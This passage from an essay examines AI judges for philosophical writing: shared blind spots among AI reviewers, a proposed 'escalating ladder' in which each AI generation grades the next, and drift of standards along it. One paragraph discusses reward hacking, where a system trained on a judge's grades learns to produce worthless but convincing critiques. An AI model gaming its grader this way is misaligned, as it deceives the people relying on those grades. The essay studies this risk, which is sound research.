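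A judge trained on LMCA could pick up Cooper's personal tastes in the same way. A judge could also pick up conclusion bias if most of the graders accept the same theory.

Noise also makes it hard to tell how good the judge is. A judge that reaches the ceiling could be nearly perfect, or it could have earned part of its score by matching the experts' quirks. *Just Ask the Model*, which compares AI ratings of research with experts' evaluations, therefore accounts for disagreement among the experts. It also cites evidence that language models use only part of the rating scale and show halo effects.

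Adding more AI judges helps less than adding more people, because AI systems tend to make similar judgments. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers matched about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. One AI reviewer found 26.9% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and three together found 46%. Three would have found about 61% if their results had been independent and every criticism had been equally easy to find. Some of the shortfall arises because certain faults are easier for everyone to notice, but the high overlap suggests that the AI systems also tend to miss the same faults.

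Human reviewers can also lose their independence. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* warns that two reviewers who read the same AI assessment may make the same mistakes, and suggests giving it to only one of them. In a study of AI-written philosophy, it would be safer not to show graders any AI assessment.

### The escalating ladder

Philosophers can't directly check the judgment of a grader that is much better at philosophy than they are. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a way around this, which he calls an "escalating ladder," in *Can AI do philosophy?*, published by the research organization Forethought. Philosophers would grade AI systems, and developers would use the grades to improve them, until some were better at philosophy than most philosophers. Those systems would then grade the next generation, which would grade the one after it, and so on.

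Each step requires graders who can assess work somewhat better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people can do this, and says it would be a bit surprising if the ability abruptly stopped at some higher level. But the ladder can also fail if the gains shrink gradually. If the first step improves a system by 10 points and each later step improves it by half as much as the one before, the total gain will never exceed 20 points.

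Errors can also build up along the ladder. Suppose each generation's idea of good philosophy correlates at 0.9 with the previous generation's, and the differences are unrelated. After five steps, the correlation with the philosophers' original standard is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Some of this change might be improvement, because better philosophers should have better standards, but someone looking at the fifth generation couldn't easily tell that from drift.

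Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different systems and trusting them where they agree. That would catch mistakes that only one system makes. It is less useful against mistakes they share, and systems trained on similar texts and the same philosophers' grades would probably share many.

Using a judge's grades to improve a system also creates a worse problem than ordinary misgrading, because a system that earns higher grades for worthless but convincing critiques will learn to write more of them. The untrained Qwen model gave grades of 0.9 or more to 17 worthless AI-written critiques, even though nobody had designed them to fool it. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* predicts that this kind of exploitation will be a major challenge if developers use its trained judge to improve AI writers. On the ladder, the philosophers would need to keep checking whether samples of highly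 graded work deserve their grades.

### Whether people can grade work better than their own

Bentham's Bulldog's example of Parfit is weak evidence for the premise, because people who read Parfit today know his reputation and what decades of critics have said about him. The ladder depends on whether philosophers could recognize an unfamiliar text as better than anything they could write, and tell which of two such texts was better.

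The premise is most plausible for arguments that are hard to invent and easy to check. In 1963, Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone has a justified true belief that doesn't seem to be knowledge. Few philosophers had thought of such cases, but many could see the problem as soon as they read them. The poker player in the counterexample game is a modest example of the same thing, since a grader can accept a good counterexample without being able to invent it.

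*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* supports the premise in a weaker sense. It says that writing out model reasoning is much more demanding for people than rating a critique, but a rating that takes less effort can still be wrong.

Other evidence is less encouraging. The five people in the counterexample game often disagreed, even though a counterexample is one of the easiest philosophical arguments to check. In machine learning, the two NeurIPS committees rarely picked the same papers for special recognition. That result gives little reason to think experts can reliably pick out the best work, though many of the papers may have been about equally good.

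Drucker and Mahowald's results also show that judging work does not always improve it. After 50 rounds with a mixture of models, the average definition had grown from 11 words to 95, but Opus's ratings of accuracy stopped improving after the second round. The models kept adding exceptions in response to counterexamples that were mostly invalid. A ladder would stop improving in the same way if the graders kept finding fault with good work and the next generation learned to satisfy them.

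Researchers could test the premise at levels where people can still check the results. In the sample study, doctoral students' essays averaged 5.5 out of 10 and published philosophers' essays 7.0. The researchers could ask other doctoral students to grade only the philosophers' 40 essays, then compare the students' scores with an expert panel's, after correcting for reliability. If the students ranked the essays almost as well as a second expert panel did, they could grade work about 1.5 points better than their own. If the students' scores barely correlated with the experts', they might be able to recognize good philosophy but not tell good from excellent.

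A harder version would use old arguments with mistakes that took the profession years to notice, and ask graders who don't know the later literature to find them. This would be difficult to run with AI judges, because their training data probably includes the published corrections, or with specialists, who have read them. But it would come closer to what the ladder requires, which is seeing further than most competent readers could at the time.
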